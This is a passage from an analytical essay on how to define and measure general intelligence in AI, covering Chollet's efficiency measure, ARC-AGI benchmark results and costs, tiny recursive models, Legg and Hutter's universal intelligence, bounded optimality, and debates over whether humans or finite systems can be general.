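Suppose two systems, Small and Large, learn to recognise edible mushrooms from photographs. Small is right 70% of the time after 50 photographs and doesn't improve after that. Large needs 1,000 photographs to reach 70%, but reaches 95% after 20,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both start with priors of 0.1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 throughout, and *ω* is 1.

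| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Experience needed for 70% | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Intelligence at a threshold of 70% | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| Experience needed for 95% | Never reaches it | 4.9 |
| Intelligence at a threshold of 95% | None | 0.095 |
| Intelligence when each is at its own best | 0.70 | 0.095 |

Small learns more from each photograph, but Large is more reliable for deciding which mushrooms are safe to eat. An efficiency measure therefore seems to rank a quick but weak learner above a useful system. The last row makes this problem worse because it uses another version of Chollet's formula, in which evaluators judge each system at the highest skill it can reach.

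His advice on comparing systems avoids much of the problem. He says that efficiency comparisons make sense only between systems that can learn the same tasks, and only at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach. By this standard, Small is the better learner at 70%, but no comparison is possible at 95%. He also wants evaluators to report separately a system's *potential*, the highest skill it can achieve.

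This is a good way to judge which system learns better, but a definition of AGI must also set a level of skill. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run tests based on his ideas, sets that level at human ability. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on its latest test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Small fails because people can learn to identify mushrooms better than Small does, and Broad fails because people can learn chess. The definition therefore includes a performance floor, but it applies to what a system can learn rather than what it already knows.

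### Computation and human work

Chollet's core formula counts only information. He lists five other factors it could include: the computation needed to learn a skill, the computation needed to use it, time, energy, and the risks a system runs while gathering experience. He left them out because he thought information was the most useful factor to measure in 2019, and because a system that needs less of it will often save energy and avoid danger too. In Wang's terms, the formula deals with insufficient knowledge but not with insufficient resources.

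Goertzel had made the opposite choice in 2010. Like his breadth measure, his "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" divides what a system achieves by the computation it uses. Suppose Small tests thousands of rules on every photograph and needs ten minutes to answer, while Large needs one minute on the same machine. Small then achieves 0.07 per minute and Large 0.95, so the ranking reverses. It could reverse again if the evaluator also counted Large's weeks of training. Goertzel's measure does not account for how many photographs each system had to see.

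Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, instead counts the work human developers do in choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as how fast a network adjusts during training. A system shows "artificial adaptive intelligence" to the extent that it performs competitively on diverse tasks without needing humans to choose these settings. Kriuk describes this as the stage between narrow and general intelligence and says no system has fully reached it.

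Kriuk's proposal accounts for expert retuning, which the other measures miss. A system that needs an expert to retune it for every job is not adapting by itself. But settings are hard to count, because a developer can remove one from the user's list by fixing it permanently, which doesn't make the system any more adaptable. Kriuk closes this loophole by also counting design choices, such as the type of network, as hyperparameters. That makes a count of zero almost impossible to reach, because somebody has to design the first version.

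### Testing with unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of colored grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The tasks need no language or schooling. They rely on what some psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist, a sense of small numbers and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in 2025, has the same format but harder rules. People average about 30 seconds per task on the first version and 300 seconds on the second.

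The test measures the share of tasks solved and doesn't calculate Chollet's ratio. It tries to hold the ratio's denominator steady by giving everyone the same few examples, relying on the same basic knowledge and keeping some tasks secret. This control has partly failed because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number codes for colors without being told them. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data, but ARC Prize (2025) could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had helped.

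The foundation reports the cost of a result beside the score. These were leading results on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2025:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner of the annual contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with repeated checking by the company Poetiq's software | 54% | About $31 |

Poetiq's software raised Gemini's score by 23 points and increased its cost almost fortyfold. Whether that was efficient depends on how much a correct answer is worth, and the foundation sensibly publishes both score and cost instead of dividing one by the other. The amount of computation can also vary while the data stay the same. On one task, Gemini 3 Pro produced 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, while its Deep Think version produced 138,000. Chollet's core formula would treat the two solutions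 alike.

### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for official evaluations and 55 private games for competitions.

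To keep the games unfamiliar, the designers used a rough version of the idea behind Chollet's formula. They checked whether a single program that played two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar.

Here the score does include efficiency. The foundation considered data, time, computation and risk, and chose to represent them all by the number of actions a player takes in a game it has never seen. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets only a quarter of the credit for that level, and later levels count for more. Trying things at random therefore lowers a model's score, but reasoning between moves does not, even if the model uses a data center to think about each move.

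The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Because it excludes people who gave up, it is somewhat stricter than a typical person's performance.

In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model OpenAI released that September, under two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. Each row below is a different setting for how much the model reasons.

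| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Total cost, Standard | Total cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

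Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard set-up by 34 points, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW also warns that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard set-up.

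The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, because the conditions are the same for all of them. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing these games remembers her reasoning from one move to the next and doesn't have to reconstruct it from notes. But ARC Prize expects a future AGI to succeed in the Standard set-up too.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and it acknowledges that this didn't happen.

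People still cost less per game than Astra. The foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra cost about $340 a game if its $18,817 run covered each of the 55 semi-private games once. Neither price measures effort precisely, since the testers were paid mostly for their time and a company sets the price of its model. Some other systems are much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one that scored 85.1% on the public games in July for $332, or about $13 a game, though its developers could study those games beforehand.

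Astra therefore learns "as efficiently as a human" if efficiency is measured in actions, but not if it is measured in money. The table leaves out what Astra learned during training, which Chollet's formula would count as priors where relevant. People also bring years of experience to the games, and nobody has measured how much prior learning either Astra or people bring. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

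### A network with seven million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a real system much like Small. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes it as a network with two layers and seven million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. TRM starts with a puzzle, a first guess at the answer and some numerical working notes. It revises the notes six times and then the answer once, goes through that cycle three times, and repeats the whole process up to 16 times.

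In Jolicoeur-Martineau's results, TRM solved 44.6% of the public test tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% in ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, solved 15.8% and 1.3%. But a system based on the much larger Grok 4 scored 79.6% and 29.4%.

A small network can still need a lot of computing power. Training TRM took about three days on four H100s, powerful chips for AI work, and *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that this was well beyond what the 2025 ARC contest allowed. ARC Prize repeated the work and, according to *trm arc prize verification*, got 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.10 per task. Claude Opus 4.5 scored six times as much for ten cents more per task. TRM also needed fewer original puzzles than the size of its training set suggests, because most of the examples were altered copies. Jolicoeur-Martineau made about a thousand copies of each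 puzzle by recoloring, turning, reflecting or shifting it. This required knowing that such changes leave a puzzle's rule intact, which counts as prior knowledge on Chollet's measure.

The dispute over TRM is about whether it can reason through new puzzles or has only adapted to one sort of test. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined the version that ARC Prize had trained. It scored 40% with its normal method, which is to answer a thousand altered copies of each puzzle and take a vote, and 29.25% with a single attempt. It had already reached 38.25% after the first round of revision, so the repeated revision that gives TRM its name added little when the model was answering puzzles.

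Each puzzle carries a label, and during training the network learns a set of numbers for each label. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the right label with a blank or random one, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, even though the network still received the puzzle. They suggest that the label may work as a key to a stored procedure for that puzzle, and they limit their findings to this one trained version of the network.

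This shows that the finished network cannot solve an unfamiliar puzzle, but not that it has memorised the answers, since the test puzzles share no labels with the training puzzles. TRM can also be defended using Chollet's distinction, because the finished network is a skill program and any intelligence lies in the procedure that trained it. That procedure works for more than one kind of puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau used it to train separate networks that solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus and 85.3% of large mazes. But she had to change the design between them, and the version that did best at Sudoku solved no mazes. TRM is better evidence that a small network can do well at a particular kind of grid puzzle than that a small system can be general.

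Later versions have improved mainly through more training or larger networks. *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training + Re-ARC* reports about 15% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 after training for twice as many rounds and on many more puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% and 8.3% on the two tests with the original kind of network, and notes that a competing model scored 53.8% and 16.0% with twice as many blocks and twice the training.

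CompressARC, another entry in the 2025 contest, is a purer case of learning from little data. It has 76,000 parameters and no prior training, and learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone. According to ARC Prize, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes on each with an ordinary graphics card, whereas a person needs about 30 seconds.

Some researchers hope to combine this sort of efficiency with the range of a language model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed a small "cognitive core", a model that would give up most of its stored facts but keep the ability to reason and look things up. ARC Prize likewise lists separating knowledge from reasoning among the ideas that AGI still needs. It says that current models reason well only in fields they already know, whereas human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in this way. This overstates the difference,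 since a good lawyer may reason badly about a broken gearbox. A core would also need enough knowledge to recognise what to look up and judge whether the answer made sense.

TRM is not such a core, because it cannot read or look anything up. If somebody built one, its small size would barely raise its score under Chollet's formula, since most of the facts it left out would be irrelevant to any given task. Its advantages would be in using less memory, energy and money, which his basic formula does not count.

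## Whether any system with finite resources can be called general

Every physical system faces tasks that are too big for it. A computer with room for a billion letters cannot memorise two billion random ones, however clever its program is. If "general" meant able to do every task, no person or machine could be general. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) reports that AI researchers broadly accept that people, given realistic limits on time and memory, do not have unlimited generality, and that any real system will learn some things unacceptably slowly. Researchers disagree about whether such limits belong in the definition of generality or only affect how much a general system can do.

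### A measure that ignores cost

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they leave resources out of the definition. For them, an environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. A sensible agent guesses one, but changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

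An agent's score is a weighted sum over all the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *V* is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Test-takers asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 are expected to answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Under this weighting, agents that generally expect simple patterns score higher.

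Broad would beat Deep on this measure. Suppose Broad's game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 1,000. Earning half the available reward in its game adds about 0.0005 to Broad's score, while earning all of it at chess adds about 10⁻³⁰¹ to Deep's. Legg and Hutter similarly rank a very simple learner above Deep Blue, because almost every environment has some regularity that the learner can exploit. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. But the weights fall so steeply with description length that medicine, engineering and most other things people care about would also count for almost nothing beside a few tiny games.

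The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure *K*. In a language with a single command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment and Deep would do well. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple languages, but admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

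The formula has no term for time or memory. Agent and environment take turns, so an agent can think for a second or a million years before acting without changing its score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, works out what might follow from each possible action and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* in general, and the forecasts would take far too much computation even if one could. Every real agent scores below AIXI, and the formula doesn't specify a score at which an agent becomes general.

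Legg and Hutter reviewed several definitions that mention limited resources, including Wang's, and judged the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent has them and a definition need not mention them. If somebody escaped them by discovering a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

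The first half of this argument misses Wang's condition that a system must cope with a shortage, not merely be finite. Wang would probably accept the odd result in the second half, since he already denies that a machine needs intelligence if it has ample knowledge and resources for everything it does. The rat is a better argument, but it concerns brain size, not speed. If the rat needed a century to choose between two doors, many people would hesitate to call it as intelligent as a person.

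Legg and Hutter describe getting the most intelligence out of a given amount of computation as a key goal of AI, and their measure already favors agents that learn from little data. Running time also matters when turning the definition into a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. As one replacement for *K*, Legg and Hutter suggest combining a program's length with its running time, because a short program that takes an enormous time to run does not seem particularly simple. This would give slow environments less weight but still not penalize slow agents.

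### A slow mind

The physicist David Deutsch also treats speed as irrelevant to generality, but for a different reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that universality is all or nothing. A calculating machine that lacks a few key instructions can do only certain sums. Once engineers add them, it can run any program and cannot become more general. Deutsch thinks the same is true of minds, because people can explain anything that has an explanation. In his view, a being that thought faster or remembered more would not have a different kind of mind, since people can make up for such differences with time and tools.

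A complete simulation of a person's brain, running at a millionth of normal speed, would take eleven and a half days to have a thought that the person has in a second. It would be useless to an employer, and most of its tasks would expire before it had understood them. But in a world slowed by the same factor, nobody would notice anything wrong. This supports Deutsch, because it suggests that slowness is a mismatch between a mind and its surroundings rather than a defect in the mind.

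His analogy with computers assumes that calling a finite system general is a claim about what its design could do with more resources. A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, so there are infinitely many programs it cannot run. We still call it a universal computer because the same design could run them if somebody kept adding memory.

Deep is not general in this sense, because extra memory would only make it better at the three things it already does. Whether Broad is general depends on why it never becomes good at chess. If it runs out of memory, more memory would let it improve. If its way of learning cannot build complicated skills out of simple ones, more memory would not help, and Deutsch would have no reason to call it universal.

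### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian take computational limits into account when defining what an intelligent agent should do. AI researchers had traditionally aimed for perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected value. A chess program could in principle find the right move by examining every continuation to the end of the game, but this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would run out of time and lose. Russell and Subramanian therefore distinguish *computable* behavior, which some program would eventually produce, from *feasible* behavior, which a program on a given machine can produce in time to be useful.

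They propose a standard called *bounded optimality*. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program *l* that maximises

*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**),

the expected value of running *l* on machine *M* in a set of environments **E**. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. That is an enormous number but a finite one, so at least one of the programs must be the best. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard never asks an agent for more than its machine can do.

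Their small example shows how the best program depends on the deadline. An agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With 3 seconds it should use the fastest procedure, with 6 the middle one, and with 8 the slowest.

A bounded-optimal agent need not be general. Deep could be bounded-optimal for a world that contained only chess, proteins and geometry. To get a general agent, the designer has to choose a wide set of environments, and even that may not be enough. Suppose a machine has enough memory either to master two games out of ten or to play all ten badly, and only wins count. The best program for it will master two games and ignore the other eight. Limited resources can therefore favour specialisation, so a designer who wants breadth has to value it for its own sake or choose tasks that give credit for partial success.

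Russell and Subramanian also describe a looser standard, under which a program is good enough if, on a machine *k* times faster, it would do as well as every other program does on the original machine, as long as *k* is not enormous. They use this standard to build an agent that works without being given a deadline. The agent runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two, four and eight seconds, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. With the three procedures above, it does nothing at first, then runs the fastest procedure twice and then the slowest. On a machine four times as fast, the slowest procedure finishes after 2.75 seconds. With this fourfold speedup, the agent is ready for any deadline, because at every moment it has an answer at least as good as any program could have produced by then on the original machine.

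### A program that tries everything

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method that works on almost any problem where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, such as factoring a number or finding a way out of a maze. The method runs all possible programs, giving each program of *l* bits about 2^(−*l*) of the running time. It checks their outputs and stops when it finds a correct answer. If some program of *l* bits can solve the problem in *t* steps, the search will solve it in roughly 2^*l* × *t* steps, without any advance information about which program to use.

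The search needs very little code and no knowledge of numbers or mazes, but it is very slow. If the shortest suitable program is 100 bits long, about the length of a dozen letters of text, the factor 2¹⁰⁰ is around 10³⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would take about 40,000 years, even if the program needed only one step.

This method shows how a larger budget affects generality. Let a problem's difficulty *h* be the smallest value of *l* + log₂ *t* among the programs that solve it. The search then needs about 2^*h* steps. With a budget of 2¹⁰ steps, or about a thousand, it solves every problem up to difficulty 10 and no harder ones. With 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, it solves every problem up to difficulty 20. This doubles its capability, the area under its success curve, but its spread stays at zero. In this idealised case, more resources let the system solve harder problems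 without changing how evenly it succeeds on the problems within its budget.

The result assumes that all kinds of task take the same amount of computation at a given difficulty. This holds here because we defined difficulty by how much computation the search needs for a task. If we instead measured difficulty by how hard tasks are for people, Levin's search would look very uneven. Recognising a friend's face is easy for a person, but a program that can do it is probably many thousands of bits long.

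Most real systems need different amounts of resources for different kinds of task. If a system needs 2^*h* steps for verbal tasks at level *h* and 4^*h* for visual ones, 2¹⁰ steps take it to level 10 in verbal tasks and level 5 in visual ones, and 2²⁰ steps take it to levels 20 and 10. If half the tasks are of each kind, the spread rises from 2.5 to 5, so the system becomes less general by that measure, although its verbal level is still twice its visual level. Some shortages also rule out a whole kind of task. A system without enough memory to store a picture cannot do even the simplest visual task. The idealisation also assumes that time is the only limit and that tasks have no deadlines.

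Levin's search is an awkward case for structural definitions too. Unlike Broad, it never learns in its basic form, so after solving a thousand mazes it would take just as long to solve the next similar one. Wang would therefore deny that it is intelligent, even though it can solve a huge variety of problems.

### No free lunch

People sometimes argue that general intelligence is impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. The theorems imply that any two learning or search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

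For example, a program might see the digits 0, 0, 0 and have to predict the next one. If all sequences of four binary digits are equally likely, then 0000 and 0001 are equally likely, and any prediction has a 50% chance of being right. The same is true after any other beginning, so no method of prediction does better on average than tossing a coin.

This conclusion requires all sequences to be equally likely. Legg and Hutter reply that they weight environments unequally, giving long sequences with a simple pattern more weight than long sequences without one. Chollet likewise observed in 2019 that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all mathematically possible tasks, because the laws of physics make some patterns much more common than others.

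So the theorems show that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world, but not that those assumptions have to be narrow. An assumption such as "simple patterns tend to continue" helps with astronomy, cooking and grammar, and a learner that relied on it could be general in any sense that matters to us. The theorems also have little to do with finite resources. The program that saw three zeros would do no better with unlimited memory and time, because it lacks information.

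In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) suggests that an AI could avoid the theorems' limits by containing many algorithms and choosing between them. But a rule for choosing between algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorems apply to it too.

### Are people general?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said there is no such thing, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He granted that a person with unlimited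 pens and paper could compute anything a computer can, but said people would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems, and that this inefficiency matters when resources are limited.

Hassabis and LeCun seem to disagree very little about what brains can do, but they judge generality differently. Hassabis considers what a system's design could learn with enough resources, while LeCun considers what the system can learn with the resources it has. Neither criterion works without some further condition. Any home computer from the 1980s could compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, yet nobody thinks it was an AGI. Hassabis avoids this problem by referring to learning, but a very slow learner with the right design would still count as general. If LeCun's criterion requires efficiency on most possible problems, no finite system can satisfy it.

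A system with finite memory cannot learn every possible rule. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 60 on-off inputs has to specify 2⁶⁰ answers, or about 10¹⁸. If a brain can store 10¹⁵ bits (a round figure for illustration), it can hold almost none of the rules of this kind. But almost all of them are long lists of random answers with no pattern, which nobody would want to learn. A brain may be able to learn a large share of the useful rules, and the counting argument has no bearing on that.

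Yampolskiy quotes another example from LeCun. Each human eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Suppose a surgeon cut the nerve of a newborn baby and reconnected the fibres in a fixed random order. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the brain's visual areas are built for input in which neighbouring fibres carry signals from neighbouring points. No information would be missing, so a learner without this specialisation could do equally well with either arrangement. Nobody has done the experiment, but it is a plausible case of a simple change that would defeat a human learner. The same specialisation probably helps babies learn to see quickly.

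Yampolskiy goes further than LeCun. He says that an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and that people fail this test. As evidence, he lists things that computers had already done by 2020, such as working out passwords from the sound of typing and estimating what people look like from recordings of their speech. To prove that a task is beyond people, he proposes estimating how fast an average person processes information and calculating whether learning the task would take more than 120 years, a generous figure for a human lifespan. A fast computer might learn the same task in seconds.

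This is a reasonable way to show that people cannot learn certain things in practice, but it treats a shortage of time as a lack of generality. The same reasoning would disqualify every machine, because for any computer with a fixed memory and a fixed deadline, we can imagine a larger one that learns something the first cannot. Yampolskiy accepts that AGI in his sense would be equal to superintelligence, but it would be more accurate to say that no finite machine could be an AGI in his sense, unless he limits the comparison to agents with similar resources. He also considers only people without computers. Deutsch would object that people have worked out how to recover passwords from typing sounds, by inventing the machines and methods that do it.

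Yampolskiy does allow for "limited domain generality", which means being general within a certain range of domains. Animals have it over a smaller range than people do. Most researchers probably mean something like this when they call people general, but it leaves open how to specify the range.

### General over which tasks, and at what cost?

According to Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, it makes no sense to say that a system is an AGI without further details. He writes the claim as

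AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*),

which means that agent *A* is an AGI relative to a family of tasks *T*, a set of weights *μ* for those tasks, a way of scoring performance *Π* and a budget *B*. The budget covers computation, memory, the number of examples, time and the use of outside tools. To qualify, the agent must satisfy nine conditions. It has to perform well on most tasks by weight, for example, and adapt to new ones, benefit from earlier experience, cope with small changes to a task and know how likely it is to succeed.

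The same system can pass or fail depending on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose it scores 0.9 on written tasks and 0.3 on visual ones, and needs an average of 0.7 to pass. If written tasks make up 80% of the total, its average is 0.78 and it passes. If the two kinds count equally, its average is 0.60 and it fails. Majumdar's own condition for breadth uses the share of tasks on which the system does well enough, but the result still depends on the weights. If the system must reach 0.7 on at least three-quarters of the tasks, it passes with the first set of weights and fails with the second.

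The budget can also change the verdict. If the pass mark on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were 50%, Gemini 3 Pro would have failed in late 2025 on a budget of one dollar per puzzle. It would have passed with Poetiq's checking software and forty dollars per puzzle, provided the evaluator counted the software as part of the system. The appropriate budget depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

Some verdicts depend less on the evaluator's choices than others. Majumdar proves that a system's lowest possible average, over all weightings of a fixed list of tasks, is its score on its worst task. If the system above scored 0.75 on written tasks and 0.72 on visual ones, its average would be at least 0.72 under any weighting, so it would always pass. The more even a system's scores are, the less its average depends on the weights. Evenness therefore has a practical value that a high average lacks, although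 it does not help with tasks missing from the list.

Majumdar also overstates how fragile a claim of AGI is. He says that if a system fails at any task in the family, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can destroy its status. His proof moves some of the weight onto a task that the system fails, but it works only if it moves more weight than the permitted rate of failure. Suppose 5% of tasks by weight may fail, and the system succeeds at every task that has weight. If 1% of the weight moves onto an impossible task, the system fails only 1% by weight, which is well within the limit. A tiny change can disqualify only a system that was already near the limit. His theorem on robustness has a similar flaw, because its proof is valid only when the permitted rate of failure is zero.

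He also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science about properties of what programs compute. But finite budgets make this problem easier. No general method can determine whether a program will ever stop, but running it for a thousand steps shows whether it stops within that limit. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, an evaluator could in principle run the agent on all of them and count its successes. For an endless family of tasks, the evaluator would have to use a sample, as examiners do with people.

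Majumdar concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive are category errors unless they specify the tasks and the method of evaluation. That seems too strong. Someone who predicts AGI by 2035 usually has a rough idea of the tasks, such as today's office work, and of an acceptable cost. The prediction is vague, but it would clearly be wrong if machines in 2035 could do hardly any of that work, and clearly right if they could do all of it for less than people are paid.

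## Whether generality needs a minimum level of performance

Majumdar wants anyone who claims to have built an AGI to state how well it must perform, but he lets them set the pass mark very low. Broad, which learns any simple task but never masters a hard one, would pass a low enough mark. Someone who still refuses to call Broad a small AGI may accept that it is broad but object that breadth at such a low level means little, and so want a performance floor, perhaps the level of an ordinary adult. Of the four main arguments for a floor, those from triviality, counting and verification justify a low one at most. The fourth, from how people use the term "AGI", supports a floor at the human level, but it concerns what to call a system, not how general the system is.

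### An agent that can do almost nothing

Speck is an imaginary agent that succeeds at every task up to difficulty 0.01 and at nothing harder. Its success curve is a perfect step, so its generality is unlimited on the measure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2021. The normalised version of the measure still gives Speck the top score of 1. A person whose success rate falls in a straight line from 100% at difficulty 0 to 0% at difficulty 10 is 500 times as capable, but scores only 0.82. A critic may say that if an agent can be perfectly general and do almost nothing, generality can't be what makes AGI worth building.

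This objection is a reconstruction, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do not discuss it. They could reply that they separated generality from capability on purpose. A button can be as round as the Moon despite being much smaller, and that is not a flaw in the idea of roundness. On this view, Speck lacks capability, so an evaluator should report both its generality and its capability.

That is a good defence of the measure, but it doesn't settle what counts as an AGI. If generality were enough, Speck would be an AGI, which hardly anyone on either side of the dispute would accept. Wang can exclude Speck if it never learns, but he would find it harder to exclude a version that learned only tasks as easy as these.

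In practice, an evaluator also can't easily tell generality from luck in very weak agents. The letter-series program that always answered "a" scored better for generality than the other one-letter programs only by luck, but a program that understood several simple patterns could have produced a similar curve. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to see a system succeed at enough tasks of different kinds, and a system close to Speck's level may not be able to do enough of them. This is a reason to require a minimum level of performance, but that minimum might be low enough for a mouse to meet.

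### Fifteen tasks or two million

Suppose we write every task as a string of 0s and 1s and let its length be its difficulty. There are 15 strings of length 3 or less, counting the empty one, so an agent that can do every task up to that length can do 15 tasks. There are 2,097,151 strings of length 20 or less, so a specialist that can do only 1% of those tasks can do about 21,000, or about 1,400 times as many. It seems odd to call the first agent general and the second narrow. On this argument, which is also a reconstruction, breadth requires capability because there are so few easy tasks.

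By design, the 2021 measure gives length 3 the same weight as length 20, although there are only 8 strings of length 3 and more than a million of length 20. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did not want an agent's generality to depend on how many questions a test happens to contain at each level.

Counting strings also exaggerates the variety of hard tasks. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, but a child learns a single method for all of them. Counting kinds of task would be fairer. Their number also grows quickly with the number of steps, since ten basic skills give ten one-step tasks but a thousand three-step sequences. So a very weak system can't do many kinds of task. It can still work in many fields, as Broad does, because simple tasks need not have much in common.

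The argument also applies above the human level. If people could do every task up to length 20 and a future machine could do every task up to length 40, people could do only about a millionth of the machine's tasks. Anyone who calls Broad narrow because it can do so little of what people can do would also have to call people narrow compared with that machine. Yampolskiy would accept that conclusion, but most people who want a human-level minimum would not.

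Breadth at a low level can also be valuable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that a species able to cope with two easy situations is more likely to thrive than one that can cope only with a single harder one, if all three situations are equally common and equally rewarding. An animal with ten units of effort can do ten tasks that take one unit each or one task that takes ten. The less it knows about which tasks it will meet, the more it gains by preparing for the easy ones. But this argument depends on the rewards being equal. Clients pay a law firm far more for one difficult case than for ten trivial letters, so a firm may have little use for a system like Broad.

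### What people expect when they hear "AGI"

A reader who commented on the online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes the argument from usage, saying that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans. The commenter argues that most people can't do the things that make humanity interesting, and that a system below the human average has little to do with the dangers that writers have linked to AGI for years. On this view, someone who has read that AGI may kill everyone will naturally take the term to mean a system capable of doing so.

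The essay's author replies that writers who discuss those dangers usually mean superintelligence, as Nick Bostrom did in his book of that name. The author also sees no reason to keep a muddled usage when writers can easily say what they mean.

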